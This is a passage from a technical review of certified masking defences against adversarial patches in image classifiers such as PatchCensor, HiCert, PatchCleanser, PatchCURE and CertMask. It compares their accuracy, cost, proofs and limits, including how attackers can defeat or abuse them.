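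The alarm is much less informative as a sign of an attack. If one image in 10,000 contained an adversarial patch, a system with this false alarm rate would raise about 2,650 false alarms for every attack it detected.

Huang and colleagues don't count alarms as errors when they calculate clean accuracy, so their figure can't be compared directly with those of McCoyd and colleagues. If alarms counted as errors, PatchCensor's clean accuracy at 2% would be 67.2%, the same as its certified accuracy, because an image counts toward both under the same condition. Huang and colleagues also list Minority Reports with a clean accuracy of 92.5% at all three settings, which is the accuracy of the network alone. The setting with the highest certified accuracy, 77.6%, has a clean accuracy of only 78.8% when alarms count as errors.

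### Comparison with covered pixels in a ResNet-50

To compare PatchCensor with Minority Reports on ImageNet, Huang and colleagues adapted the older method. They used the same number of mask positions as in PatchCensor and replaced the small convolutional network with a pretrained ResNet-50. On intact images, this network was nearly as accurate as the ViT, at 80.6%. They also fine-tuned both networks on images with randomly hidden regions. The table shows certified accuracy:

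| Adversarial patch | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | ResNet-50, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 72.0% | 62.7% | 73.7% | 61.8% |
| 2.0% | 67.2% | 56.0% | 69.4% | 56.3% |
| 8.2% | 56.4% | 42.9% | 60.5% | 48.2% |
| 25.0% | 37.1% | 24.1% | 45.6% | 34.8% |

Without fine-tuning, the ViT was 9 to 14 points ahead of the ResNet. Since the two networks started with similar clean accuracy, the difference must come mainly from how well they handle missing regions. Fine-tuning lowered the ResNet's clean accuracy by about five points and raised the ViT's by almost one.

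This comparison changes both the architecture and the method of removal, so it doesn't show that attention masks are better than covered pixels. Testing a ViT with grey squares in place of attention masks would separate their effects. Xiang and colleagues provide some evidence that covering pixels can work just as well. They ran Minority Reports with their own set of masks and certified 74.3% of ImageNet images against an adversarial patch covering 2% of the image, more than PatchCensor did even after fine-tuning, though their base network was stronger. At another setting, the defence kept a clean accuracy of about 84% with alarms counted as errors, higher than PatchCensor's ViT reaches with alarms ignored, but its certified accuracy was only about 60%.

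The comparison on CIFAR-10 is even less direct. Against an adversarial patch of 2.4%, Huang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 84.1% for PatchCensor, which uses a pretrained network with 86 million parameters, and 77.6% for the original Minority Reports, which uses a network with 600,000. With the adapted ResNet-50, Minority Reports reaches 83.3%, less than one point below PatchCensor. But that ResNet figure matches the run with fine-tuning at the next mask size, while the PatchCensor figure matches the run without fine-tuning. With fine-tuning for both methods, the gap at that size is five points.

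### Fine-tuning and traffic signs

How much fine-tuning helps depends on the images. Averaged over the seven sizes of adversarial patch, it changed certified accuracy as follows:

| Dataset | PatchCensor | Adapted Minority Reports |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +4.4 points | +4.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | +5.4 | +33.4 |
| Food-101, photographs of dishes | −0.7 | +8.3 |
| GTSRB, German traffic signs | +26.9 | +19.0 |

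These averages follow from the paper's tables. The ResNet's gain of 19.02 points is for traffic signs, though the paper's text gives it as the gain on Food-101.

On CIFAR-10, the ResNet is almost unusable with large masks unless it is fine-tuned. At the 25% size, fine-tuning raises its certified accuracy from 18.5% to 65.6%, ahead of the fine-tuned ViT's 55.9%. This is the main exception to the ViT's lead, and it begins at an adversarial patch size of 18.4%. Huang and colleagues infer that a convolutional network trained for missing regions can be more robust than a ViT on a simpler dataset.

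On Food-101, fine-tuning lowered PatchCensor's clean accuracy and reduced its certified accuracy at the 2% patch size from 72.3% to 67.6%, but raised certified accuracy at the 25% size from 36.6% to 42.3%. The average obscures this difference. Huang and colleagues used the same training configuration for both networks and suggest it may not have been the best for the ViT. A defender who expects only small patches should therefore check whether the network does better without fine-tuning.

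Traffic signs are the hardest case. Without fine-tuning, the ViT labels 97.4% of the clean signs correctly, far more than it does on ImageNet, but its certified accuracy collapses as the masks grow:

| Adversarial patch | Certified accuracy | After fine-tuning | Alarms after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 70.3% | 83.1% | 16.0% |
| 2.0% | 40.9% | 70.3% | 28.8% |
| 8.2% | 18.4% | 49.3% | 50.1% |
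| 25.0% | 6.7% | 28.3% | 71.1% |

Huang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the object. A sign fills most of its image, so a mask nearly always hides part of it, and the hidden part may be what distinguishes it from similar signs. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a network classifies a 50 km/h sign correctly without a mask, but as 100 km/h under some of the masks. A dog in an ImageNet image is still recognisable with an ear hidden, whereas a speed limit can depend on one digit. High clean accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many images a masking test can certify.

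The paper gives two sets of results for traffic signs at the 2% patch size, both after fine-tuning. PatchCensor has a clean accuracy of 99.89% and a certified accuracy of 83.71% in the overview of datasets, but 97.09% and 70.33% in the detailed results. The adapted Minority Reports also has a higher certified accuracy in the overview, 54.65% instead of 48.35%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The detailed results are safer to use because they agree with the average gain of 26.9 points that the paper reports for traffic signs.

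### The cost of masking every position

Checking one image against a 32-pixel adversarial patch takes 145 predictions, 144 with a mask and one without. A GPU can run many of them in parallel, which reduces the wait but not the computation. The system can stop at the first disagreement, so it may raise an alarm sooner than it could verify a label. Larger adversarial patches need fewer predictions because a larger mask has fewer possible positions. A patch covering 25% of the image takes 50 predictions, about a third as many.

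The choice of network matters more. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet images, the smallest of three ViTs with 16-pixel image patches, with 22 million parameters, was the fastest and had the highest certified accuracy. Its latency was similar to that of the adapted ResNet-50. Huang and colleagues suggest that the small model overfits less and so handles masks better, but they didn't test this explanation. With a sample of 1,000 images, each accuracy figure is uncertain by about three percentage points, so the accuracy ranking is less certain than the difference in speed.

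Larger image patches reduce the computation further. A ViT-B/32 divides a 224-pixel image into a 7 by 7 grid. A 32-pixel adversarial patch then touches at most 2×2 image patches, so there are 36 masks instead of the 144 needed for ViT-B/16, and each prediction processes 50 tokens instead of 197. Together, these changes reduce the number of multiplications to about a sixteenth. Huang and colleagues found that this model was faster than the ResNet-50 version and had a certified accuracy similar to that of ViT-B/16.

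The disadvantage of ViT-B/32's larger tokens is a coarser choice of mask sizes. To cover a 47-pixel adversarial patch, ViT-B/16 needs a mask of 4×4 tokens, which is 64 pixels wide, while ViT-B/32 needs 3×3 tokens, which is 96 pixels wide and hides more than twice the area.

A defender can also keep the 16-pixel image patches and move a larger mask in larger steps, as McCoyd and colleagues proposed for pixels. A 4×4 mask that moves two tokens at a time still covers every 3×3 block in the grid with 36 positions, which takes about a quarter of the computation of the full test. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet would be at least 61.9%, because the network without fine-tuning achieves that figure when its predictions have to agree for all 121 positions of the 4×4 mask, which include these 36. That is at most about five points below the 67.2% of the full test.

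For real-time systems, Huang and colleagues suggest running a faster method on most video frames and PatchCensor only on the critical ones. The guarantee then covers only the frames that PatchCensor checks.

### Using the confidence of masked predictions

PatchCensor's test does not use the network's confidence in each masked prediction. PatchGuard++ (2021) does, to reduce false alarms. According to Zhou and colleagues, it raises an alarm only if a masked prediction disagrees with the unmasked label and its confidence is above a threshold. This makes the condition for certification stricter, because all masked predictions must be correct and also exceed the threshold. Otherwise, when a patch changes the unmasked label, the one masked prediction that is still correct might have too little confidence to trigger the alarm.

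Zhou and colleagues use confidence for the opposite purpose in a detector called HiCert, which they published in a journal in 2026. They want to certify images on which some masked predictions are wrong, and they observed that on ImageNet the network is usually not very confident in these wrong predictions. HiCert has two rules, with a threshold τ between 0 and 1:

- It certifies a labelled image if every wrong masked prediction has a confidence below τ.
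- It raises an alarm if any masked prediction disagrees with the unmasked label, or if any masked prediction that agrees with it has a confidence below τ.

This works because the mask that covers the adversarial patch gives the same prediction, with the same confidence, as on the clean image. Suppose an attacker changes the label of a certified image to a wrong label z. If the prediction with the patch covered isn't z, it disagrees with the attacked label and triggers the alarm. If it is z, it was already wrong on the clean image, so its confidence is below τ, which triggers the alarm under the second half of the rule. With the 50 km/h sign, an attacker might make every prediction 100 km/h, but the one with the patch covered would still have its original low confidence.

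Zhou and colleagues report that on ImageNet with a 2% adversarial patch, HiCert's certified accuracy is 0.1 points below its clean accuracy. The gap was 9.1 points for ViP, a 2022 detector that applies the same test as PatchCensor. In a later paper on their recovery method MRCert, Zhou and colleagues give PatchCensor, ViP and HiCert as their examples of certified detection by masking.

HiCert can raise an alarm on a correctly labelled image even without an attack, so the 0.1-point gap doesn't mean that it accepts almost every correct label. It raises an alarm on every correctly labelled image that it certifies and PatchCensor doesn't, because at least one masked prediction disagrees with the label. It also raises alarms on some images whose predictions all agree, because one has low confidence. PatchCensor would accept these images. At τ = 1, HiCert both certifies and raises an alarm on every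 image.

HiCert also protects images for which the older test can miss an attack. An attacker can often make all the predictions for such an image agree on a wrong label, and HiCert's confidence rule catches this. Zhou and colleagues report that fewer wrong labels pass without an alarm as a result. However, the additional images wouldn't count towards certified accuracy as McCoyd and colleagues define it, because an image must also pass without an alarm when nobody has attacked it.

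## What a passed masking test guarantees

An image passes PatchCensor's test if the unmasked prediction and all the masked predictions agree. The proof that a wrong label can't pass compares an attacked image with its clean original, and it requires the original to pass the test too. With its quantifiers, the guarantee is:

For every clean image x that passes, and for every x' in A(x): if x' also passes, then f(x') = f(x).

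An attacker who starts from an image that passes the masking test can't change its label without failing the test. If f(x) is the correct label, any attack that produces a wrong label therefore raises an alarm.

In use, the system receives a single image, which may be x or x'. A pass does not show that the image is unattacked or that its label is correct. An attacked image passes if the adversarial patch changes no prediction. At the 2% patch size, the network also consistently mislabels 6.3% of unattacked ImageNet images, and these pass too.

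When an attacked image passes, a weaker conclusion still follows, that its clean original either had the same label or would have raised an alarm. The guarantee works in both directions because if changing one square turns x into x', changing the same square turns x' back into x. But the user doesn't have the original and can't check which is true, so the guarantee is of little use to someone who has to act on the label. In their paper on MRCert, Zhou and colleagues say that certified detection by masking gives no guarantee at all after deployment, which is slightly too strong.

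### A mud turtle that passes as a terrapin

Huang and colleagues describe a verified prediction as one that no attacker has influenced and that the user can trust. Later in the same paper, they give a counterexample, an ImageNet photograph of a mud turtle. Counting each prediction as one vote, they report:

| | Votes for mud turtle | Votes for terrapin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | 69 | 53 | "mud turtle", with an alarm |
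| Attacked photograph | 0 | 122 | "terrapin", verified |

The total of 122 predictions is consistent with a mask of 4×4 tokens, which has 121 positions, plus one prediction on the unmasked image. A mask of this size covers adversarial patches up to 48 pixels wide, or 4.6% of the image's area. The network labels the clean photograph correctly, but it predicts terrapin, a similar-looking turtle, for 53 of the masked versions.

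Such an attack can succeed even though one mask hides the adversarial patch completely:

1. The attacker picks one of the 53 masks under which the clean photograph already gets the label "terrapin".
2. The attacker places the adversarial patch inside the area that this mask hides. By non-interference, the prediction with this mask remains "terrapin".
3. If the adversarial patch touches a full 4×4 block of image patches, every other mask leaves part of it visible. The attacker can therefore influence the other 121 predictions, and adjusts the pixels until they all become "terrapin" too.

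The attacker can't change the one prediction made with the adversarial patch fully masked, but that prediction was already wrong before the attack. If the same patch had been under any of the 68 masks that give "mud turtle", one correct prediction would have remained, and the disagreement would have triggered the alarm.

However, the attacker can't freely choose the wrong label. An attacked image passes only if its label matches the prediction under the covering mask, and that prediction is the same as for the clean image under the same mask. A wrong label can therefore pass only if the model already predicts it for the clean image under at least one mask. For the turtle, "terrapin" is the only such label. This limit applies to every clean image, including those that fail the test.

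Huang and colleagues point out that most people would also struggle to tell the two turtles apart. But masks can cause more dangerous confusions. Some masks turn the 50 km/h sign into 100 km/h, and Zhou and colleagues show an attacked version of this sign on which all the predictions agree.

The guarantee is also weaker for images that the network mislabels before any attack. Huang and colleagues aim to detect label changes, while Zhou and colleagues argue that a detector should catch every wrong label on an attacked image. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a network misreads a cliff warning sign as a no-limit sign. The clean sign raises an alarm, but an attacker could alter the image to silence the alarm while keeping the wrong label. Huang and colleagues wouldn't count this as a successful attack, because the label stays the same. The agreement test offers almost no protection here. Of 8,751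 ImageNet images that their network misclassified, Zhou and colleagues found only one for which every masked prediction was correct.

### The statistical reading

Huang and colleagues reply that the wrong votes come from an imperfect network, not from the attacker, and that a developer can estimate before deployment how common they are. They interpret the certificate as a statement about a whole distribution of images. For an image drawn from it, the prediction is correct and no attacker can falsify it with probability θ, where θ is the certified accuracy. This gives a bound on undetected errors:

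P(a wrong label passes) ≤ 1 − certified accuracy

If an ImageNet image is drawn at random and then attacked with a 2% adversarial patch, the probability of an undetected wrong label is at most 1 − 0.672 = 32.8%. The proof rules out such a label for 67.2% of images, and the bound counts the attack as successful on all the others.

The attacks by Zhou and colleagues suggest that this worst case is realistic. The bound on ImageNet was 30.7% for their version of the agreement test, which covers pixels, and their attacks passed the test with a wrong label on more than a quarter of the images.

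The bound also assumes that the images in use resemble the test set, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, so it does not hold for an attacker who can choose the scene. For example, someone who wants to put a sticker on one of a town's road signs can photograph them all, run the masked predictions on a copy of the network and pick a sign that fails the test. The attack may then work every time on that sign.

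Even if the assumption holds, 32.8% is only an upper bound on the share of wrong labels among all attacked images, while a user needs to know the share among images that pass. The next table gives the second share for 10,000 ImageNet images and a 2% adversarial patch, assuming that attacks succeed on every uncertified image and trigger an alarm on every certified one.

| Share of images attacked | Images that pass | Wrong labels among them | Error rate |
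|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7,350 | 630 | 8.6% |
| 1% | 7,309 | 657 | 9.0% |
| 10% | 6,943 | 895 | 12.9% |
| 50% | 5,315 | 1,955 | 36.8% |
| 100% | 3,280 | 3,280 | 100% |

In the last row, every image that passes has a wrong label, although the bound of 32.8% still holds. If attacks are rare, the network's ordinary errors matter far more than attacks, and a pass is a fairly good sign that the label is correct. Tests on clean images can't show how common attacks will be.

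Huang and colleagues correctly add that certified recovery can't guarantee a correct label either, because the network may mislabel the clean image. But that doesn't explain the error on the turtle image, which the network labelled correctly until the attack.

### Alarms on demand

The guarantee counts an alarm as a success, so it places no limit on how many alarms an attacker can cause. For a 32-pixel adversarial patch, the defense compares 145 predictions, and the attacker can cause an alarm by making just one disagree with the others. On a certified image, changing the prediction for the unmasked image is always enough. This is easy on an undefended ViT-B/16, even with a smaller patch.

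Whether forced alarms matter depends on the fallback. Zhou and colleagues describe a checkpoint where staff inspect people and items less closely if the image passes. Someone who triggers the alarm with a sticker on their face only gets a closer inspection. Forced alarms could still slow the queue, but the checkpoint would have carried out that inspection anyway. Zhou and colleagues compare this to earthquake warnings, where people accept many false alerts for the sake of safety.

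Huang and colleagues suggest that a driving assistant could ask the human driver to take over, or choose a cautious manoeuvre. Asking the driver works if the driver is paying attention and has enough time. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 140 metres in the five seconds a distracted driver might need. The driver must also cope with false alarms. If video frames caused them as often as ImageNet photographs do, a system that checked ten frames per second would raise two to three false alarms every second. If the fallback is an emergency stop, an attacker can trigger it with a suitable sticker.

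Zhou and colleagues suggest reducing false alarms by taking several pictures in quick succession, because similar images often give different results. However, accepting a label as soon as one picture passes gives the attacker several chances. Requiring every picture to pass is safer but raises more alarms.

### Regions that no single mask covers

The 3×3 mask for ViT-B/16 covers any square up to 33 pixels wide. A 34-pixel square can extend over four rows and four columns of image patches, in which case even the best-placed mask leaves one row and one column of the square's pixels visible. The test may still raise an alarm, but the proof no longer applies, because no masked prediction is certain to be free of the attacker's influence.

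The limit applies to the adversarial patch's size in the image, which depends on its distance from the camera. A sticker that appears 32 pixels wide at 20 metres appears about 64 pixels wide at 10 metres. The defender must therefore plan for the shortest distance at which the label matters. Planning for 64 pixels instead of 32 lowers PatchCensor's certified accuracy on ImageNet by about 11 points.

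The region must also fit under a mask, however small its area. A strip of tape four pixels high across the full width of the image covers 896 pixels, fewer than the 1,024 in a 32-pixel square, but no 3×3 mask can hide it. Huang and colleagues note that their method also works with rectangular masks. A mask of 14×2 tokens has 13 possible positions, at least one of which would cover the strip wherever it lies, though each position hides 14% of the image.

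Two separate stickers defeat the test in a different way. If they are too far apart for one mask, all 145 predictions include some of the attacker's pixels, and even a certified image loses its guarantee. Huang and colleagues leave this case to future work. Zhou and colleagues solve it by applying two masks at once and trying every pair. With 144 masks, the number of pairs is

144 · 143 / 2 = 10,296

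This is about 71 times as many masked predictions as before. Pairs of different masks are enough, because if one mask covers both stickers, every pair that includes it does too. Three stickers would require 487,344 combinations. Using fewer, larger masks greatly reduces the number of predictions, since 36 masks form only 630 pairs.

Each pair of 3×3 masks can hide up to 18 image patches, or 9.2% of the image, so more masked predictions will be wrong. When Zhou and colleagues tested HiCert with two adversarial patches, and with one rectangular patch, certified accuracy changed by at most 2% and false alarms increased modestly. But HiCert can certify images on which some masked predictions are wrong, so these results are little evidence of how well PatchCensor would perform. Huang and colleagues mention probabilistic voting as another way to avoid testing so many combinations, but its guarantee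 would be probabilistic rather than certain.

### An adversarial patch over the object

The guarantee holds for certified images even if the attacker places the adversarial patch directly on the object. But fewer images qualify, because the mask that hides the adversarial patch also hides the object. If the object is small enough to fit under a mask, the network has to predict the label from the background. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that the network recognised the object itself.

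Huang and colleagues measured the effect of object size by shrinking CIFAR-10 pictures from 32×32 to 20×20 pixels and padding them back to full size. The adversarial patch stayed at 5×5 pixels, so it could cover 6.3% of the shrunken picture instead of 2.4%. PatchCensor's clean accuracy fell only from 98.8% to 96.7%, but its certified accuracy fell from 88.9% to 66.6%.

If a sticker hides the number on a speed limit sign, the remaining pixels may not contain enough information to recover it, so an alarm may be the best possible result. Huang and colleagues use this to argue for detection over recovery.

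### Natural damage

The guarantee also covers natural damage, such as a smudge on the lens, if the damage fits inside one square of the allowed size and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. If the undamaged image passes the test with the correct label, the system either returns that label for the damaged image or raises an alarm. Natural obstructions are often larger than 2% of the image, which is one reason Huang and colleagues also tested much larger sizes. Far fewer images have a certificate at those sizes.

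A smudged image passes the test if the smudge changes no prediction, because the test doesn't detect damage itself. An image with an unexpected object, such as a deer on a road, also passes if every prediction remains "road". The guarantee still holds, although the deer may be what matters most to a driver.

A smudge that stays on the lens also affects protection against stickers. The clean image x is then the smudged picture without the sticker, and the guarantee applies only if that picture would pass the masking test. To estimate how often the guarantee applies, a developer has to measure certified accuracy on images with the same smudge.

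Fog, motion blur and poor light alter the whole image, as do faint adversarial changes to every pixel. No mask can hide such a change, so the predictions may all shift to the same wrong label and the image will still pass the test. The proof still covers a sticker photographed in fog if the same foggy scene would pass without the sticker, but certified accuracy measured on clear photographs doesn't show how often foggy scenes pass.

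## Recovering the correct label by masking more than once

When masked predictions conflict, single-mask detection can only raise an alarm, because wrong labels may outnumber the correct one. Xiang and colleagues solve this in PatchCleanser by masking a second region and checking which of the conflicting labels stays the same. This gives certified recovery instead of detection.

### Two rounds of masks

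PatchCleanser uses a covering mask set and sets the hidden pixels to zero. It classifies an image as follows:

1. Classify the image under each mask. If all these one-mask predictions agree, return their label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label. Every mask that gives a different label is a dissenting mask.
3. Keep one dissenting mask in place, add each mask of the set in turn, and classify again. If all these two-mask predictions equal the dissenting label, return it. If not, discard that label and try the next dissenting mask.
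4. If no dissenting label survives, return the most common label from step 1.

The cat image from the detection example has four masks, A to D, and only mask B covers the adversarial patch. The labels below are again invented, on the assumption that the network recognises the clean cat under every pair of masks.

| Attack | A | B | C | D | Second round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes every label it can reach | dog | cat | dog | dog | B plus any mask gives "cat" | "cat" |
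| Changes one label | cat | cat | cat | dog | D plus B gives "cat", which rules out "dog" | "cat", as the most common label |
| Produces two wrong labels | dog | cat | fox | dog | C plus B gives "cat", which rules out "fox"; B plus any mask gives "cat" | "cat" |

### Why a wrong label cannot survive

Let fᵢⱼ(x) be the prediction for image x with masks i and j both applied. If i and j are the same mask, this is a one-mask prediction. PatchCleanser certifies a labelled image x with correct label y if

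fᵢⱼ(x) = y for every pair of masks i and j.

Now let x' be any attacked version of x in A(x), and let c be a mask that covers the whole adversarial patch. With mask c in place, x and x' are identical, so f꜀ⱼ(x') = f꜀ⱼ(x) = y for every second mask j. A wrong label z would have to come from one of three steps, and each is impossible:

- **Step 1.** Mask c alone gives y, so the one-mask predictions can't all agree on z.
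- **Step 3.** If a dissenting mask i gives z, the system also tries i together with c. That prediction is y, so the system discards z.
- **Step 4.** If z were the most common label, c would be a dissenting mask. Every two-mask prediction with c is y, so step 3 would already have returned y.

The system always returns some label, so it must return y. It never needs to know which mask is c.

The proof relies only on non-interference, so it holds for any classifier when the masking is done on pixels. A defender could also run the same two rounds of masking on the tokens of a standard ViT, using an attention mask in every layer.

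Failing the pair condition doesn't prove that an attack exists. Using a ViT, Xiang and colleagues certified 63.6% of 1,000 ImageNet images. PatchCleanser classified 77.2% correctly under a weak attack and 69.9% under a stronger one that tried more positions and ran longer. The undefended ViT got none right under the stronger attack. But both attacks targeted the undefended network, so an attack designed for PatchCleanser might lower its accuracy further.

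### Counting the predictions

If a mask moves in steps of s pixels, it must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide to ensure that some mask position fully covers an adversarial patch of width p, wherever the patch is. PatchCleanser normally uses six mask positions in each direction. For a 32-pixel adversarial patch in a 224-pixel image, this gives a step of 33 pixels and 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide.

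Certifying an image takes 36 · 35 / 2 = 630 predictions with two different masks and 36 with one, or 666 in total. Classifying an image usually takes far fewer. If the one-mask predictions agree, the system stops after 36. Otherwise, each mask whose prediction differs from the majority adds at most 35 more predictions. On clean ImageNet images, the ViT version took 672 milliseconds per image on average, about 40 times as long as the undefended network.

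A defender can save time by using fewer, larger masks. With four masks, each 128 pixels wide, the average time fell to 79 milliseconds. Clean accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 82.7%, but certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%. Two of these large masks can together hide 63% of the image, which makes the pair condition much harder to meet.

Xiang and colleagues also describe a faster second round, called challenger masking. It takes two masks that disagree, applies both together, and keeps the mask whose label matches the result. On a certified image, a mask that covers the adversarial patch is never eliminated, because adding any other mask still gives the correct label. Each comparison eliminates one mask, so 36 masks need at most 36 + 35 = 71 predictions. Certified accuracy stays the same, but clean accuracy is slightly lower because, on images that PatchCleanser can't certify, a wrong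 label has to pass fewer tests.

### Accuracy on ImageNet

The next table shows results for a 32-pixel adversarial patch, which covers 2% of the image. The ResMLP network, like MLP-Mixer, combines image patches without attention. The fine-tuned networks were trained on images with two randomly placed 128-pixel squares hidden, a technique called Cutout.

| Network | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, PatchCleanser with fine-tuning | Certified, no fine-tuning | Certified, fine-tuned |
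|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 84.8% | 83.9% | 59.4% | 62.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.3% | 81.6% | 41.6% | 53.0% |
| ResMLP | 80.2% | 79.4% | 53.1% | 53.8% |

Both the ViT and the ResNet receive images with covered pixels here, so a difference in removal method can't explain the ViT's lead, as it could in PatchCensor's comparison. Their pretraining differs, though, which may explain part of the gap. Fine-tuning helps the ResNet most, as one would expect if missingness bias causes many of its errors.

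On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning matters much more. It raised certified accuracy from 77.5% to 89.1% for the ViT and from 39.4% to 78.8% for the ResNet. On photographs of house numbers, where a mask can hide part of a digit, the ViT's certified accuracy rose from 18.4% to 71.7%.

Certified accuracy on ImageNet falls to 46.1% for a 64-pixel adversarial patch and 20.5% for a 112-pixel one. It also varies widely between classes. Xiang and colleagues certified every test image of hamsters but only 4% of those showing Appenzellers, a dog breed that closely resembles others in the dataset. Certified accuracy was generally higher for images with larger objects.

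The same algorithm can handle other patch shapes if the mask set covers them. Masks of six rectangular shapes are enough to cover every rectangular patch with at most 1% of the image's pixels. On a sample of 500 images, certified accuracy against all these rectangles was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for a 1% square. For two adversarial patches, the algorithm uses pairs of masks in place of single masks, so certification requires testing combinations of four masks. Certified accuracy was 45.8% against two 1% squares and 63.2% against one 2% square.

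### Training on the hardest pairs

A single wrong prediction among the 666 is enough to prevent certification. Random Cutout mostly trains a network on typical masks, although the certificate depends on the worst pair. Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, found that networks trained this way still misclassified some images in which plenty of the object was visible. Their alternative, Greedy Cutout, looks for masks that the network finds difficult:

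1. Apply each mask alone and keep the one that gives the highest loss, a measure of how little confidence the network has in the correct class.
2. Keep that mask in place, try the others as a second mask, and choose the one that raises the loss most.
3. Train the network to give the correct label for the image with both masks.

With 36 masks, the greedy search takes 71 predictions per training image instead of 666. It may miss the worst pair, because two masks that each do little harm alone can hide an object together. A faster version first tries nine large masks, then the four smaller masks that together cover the most harmful large one. It repeats this for the second mask, for 26 predictions in all. Saha and colleagues report that this performs about as well as the full greedy search.

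For a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and an adversarial patch covering 3% of the image, their training raised certified accuracy from 58.1% to 62.3%. With only nine masks at test time, certified accuracy rose from 52.5% to 57.7%. The training doesn't change PatchCleanser's proof or the number of predictions it makes at test time, but it can't help much when a pair of masks hides the entire object.

### Masking partway through the network

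Most of PatchCleanser's computation comes from running the entire network for every mask. In PatchCURE, Xiang and colleagues instead run the early layers once, then hide tokens in their output and rerun only the later layers for each mask, using the same two-round algorithm.

This is safe only if the early layers keep the attack within a limited area. The receptive field of a token is the part of the image that can affect it. If the receptive field is r pixels wide, and those of neighbouring tokens lie s pixels apart, an adversarial patch of width p can corrupt at most

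⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

tokens in each direction. For a 32-pixel adversarial patch and tokens 16 pixels apart, the limit is 3 if each token depends only on its own image patch. With global attention, r is 224 and the formula gives 16, which is more than the 14 tokens in a row, so no token is certain to be clean.

PatchCURE restricts early attention to small windows, such as strips of 14×1 tokens. A 32-pixel adversarial patch touches at most three strips, so at least 11 remain clean. The mask has to hide the corrupted strips completely, because attention may have spread the attack along their full length.

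Local attention makes the network less accurate, since each early token draws on less of the image. The defender can choose how many layers to restrict. With 36 masks and a 12-layer network, one round of masking requires the following number of layer computations:

| Layers before the mask | Layer computations | Compared with the undefended network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 · 36 = 432 | 36 times |
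| 6 | 6 + 6 · 36 = 222 | 18.5 times |
| 11 | 11 + 36 = 47 | 3.9 times |

Strips reduce the computation further because a mask only has to move in one direction, so a mask three strips wide has 12 possible positions instead of 36. But repeating even one full Transformer layer for every mask still requires substantial computation. So in their fastest versions, Xiang and colleagues replace the later layers with a simple linear combination of the tokens and a classification head.

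These versions run at about the speed of an undefended ViT, and their certified accuracy on ImageNet is more than 18 points higher than earlier defences of similar speed. In the PatchCleanser comparison, the best of those earlier defences certified 26.0% of images against an adversarial patch covering 2% of the image. PatchCURE's fastest versions therefore appear to certify at least 44%. That is about as many as PatchCleanser certifies with four masks, which takes nearly five times as long as an undefended ViT.

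PatchCURE with no early layers is the same as PatchCleanser, the slow extreme. When Zhou and colleagues tested the version with strips in the first six layers, it had a certified accuracy of 53.4% and a clean accuracy of 81.4%. This puts it between the two extremes, though the comparison is approximate because training differed.

### Can one round be enough?

CertMask, presented at AAAI 2026, uses only one round of masking. Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5% for a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with an adversarial patch covering 2% of the image, 13.4 percentage points above PatchCleanser. Clean accuracy is 84.5%.

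Their masks overlap so that every possible adversarial patch lies wholly inside at least k of them. A mask of width M covers an adversarial patch of width p in M − p + 1 whole-pixel positions, which the paper approximates as M − p. Splitting k into two factors, k = a · b, and spacing the masks (M − p)/a pixels apart horizontally and (M − p)/b vertically gives the required overlap. Masks that cross the edge of the image continue on the opposite side. An image L pixels wide and high then needs

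N = ⌈aL / (M − p)⌉ · ⌈bL / (M − p)⌉

masks. CertMask classifies the image under each of them and applies this rule:

- If all the predictions agree, return their label.
- If they disagree and one class has exactly k votes, return that class as the certified prediction.
- Otherwise, return the class with the most votes.

The rule depends on the model still predicting the correct label under the k masks that cover the adversarial patch. The paper's theorems cover only where to place the masks and how many are needed. Lyu and colleagues do not prove that the vote returns the correct class or say what test an image must pass to count as certified.

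Coverage alone isn't enough, as the paper's own settings show. For the 2% adversarial patch, p is 32, M is 48 and k is 3 · 2 = 6, which gives 42 · 28 = 1,176 masks. A square of only 16×16 pixels, well within the attacker's limit, fits inside at least 6 · 4 = 24 masks, and the predictions under those masks stay correct. If the attacker changes all the other predictions to the same wrong class, no class has exactly six votes, and the wrong class wins by a large majority.

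An attacker who uses the full 32-pixel square can also defeat the rule. If six masks cover the square, the attacker can leave one other prediction correct and change the rest. The correct class then has seven votes, so the rule again returns the majority label, which is wrong. An attacker may not have such precise control over a particular network, but a certificate has to exclude this possibility.

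No voting rule that uses only the one-mask labels can solve the problem, because images with different correct labels can produce the same votes. Suppose the masks that cover a certain spot in the top left give "cat", and all the others give "dog". The image may show a cat with an adversarial patch in the top left, so that only the masks covering the patch give the correct label. Or it may show a dog with an adversarial patch in the bottom right, designed to make the model predict "cat" when the top-left spot is masked. Both are possible even if every one-mask prediction on the clean image was correct. PatchCleanser resolves the conflict by covering both spots at once.

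The reported accuracies would make sense if CertMask counted an image as certified whenever all its one-mask predictions were correct. That condition is enough to certify detection but not recovery. For a 3% adversarial patch, certified accuracy fell from 78.6% at k = 1 to 74.0% at k = 6, as expected if each additional mask were another chance to fail. The 75.5% is also close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues measured for single-mask detection. If this interpretation is right, the 13.4-point gain comes from comparing detection with recovery, which is harder to certify.

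The claimed reduction in computation is also doubtful. Lyu and colleagues point out that their method's computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number. But their formula gives 1,176 masks in this setting, whereas PatchCleanser with 36 masks needs at most 666 different predictions. Challenger masking needs at most 71 and has a proof.

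### Certificates for images that are already attacked

Checking PatchCleanser's certificate requires the correct label, which a deployed system doesn't have for its input image x̂. The system could instead use the network's unmasked prediction f(x̂), and certify the image if every two-mask prediction matches it. Zhou and colleagues show that this rule never certifies a successful attack on an image that has PatchCleanser's certificate.

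Suppose an image x is certified with label "cat", and an attack changes the unmasked prediction to "dog". The mask that covers the adversarial patch still gives "cat", which disagrees with the unmasked prediction, so the system can't certify the attacked image. PatchCleanser will still return "cat", but the user has no proof that this label is correct. Adding more masks to the same rule doesn't help, because that disagreement remains.

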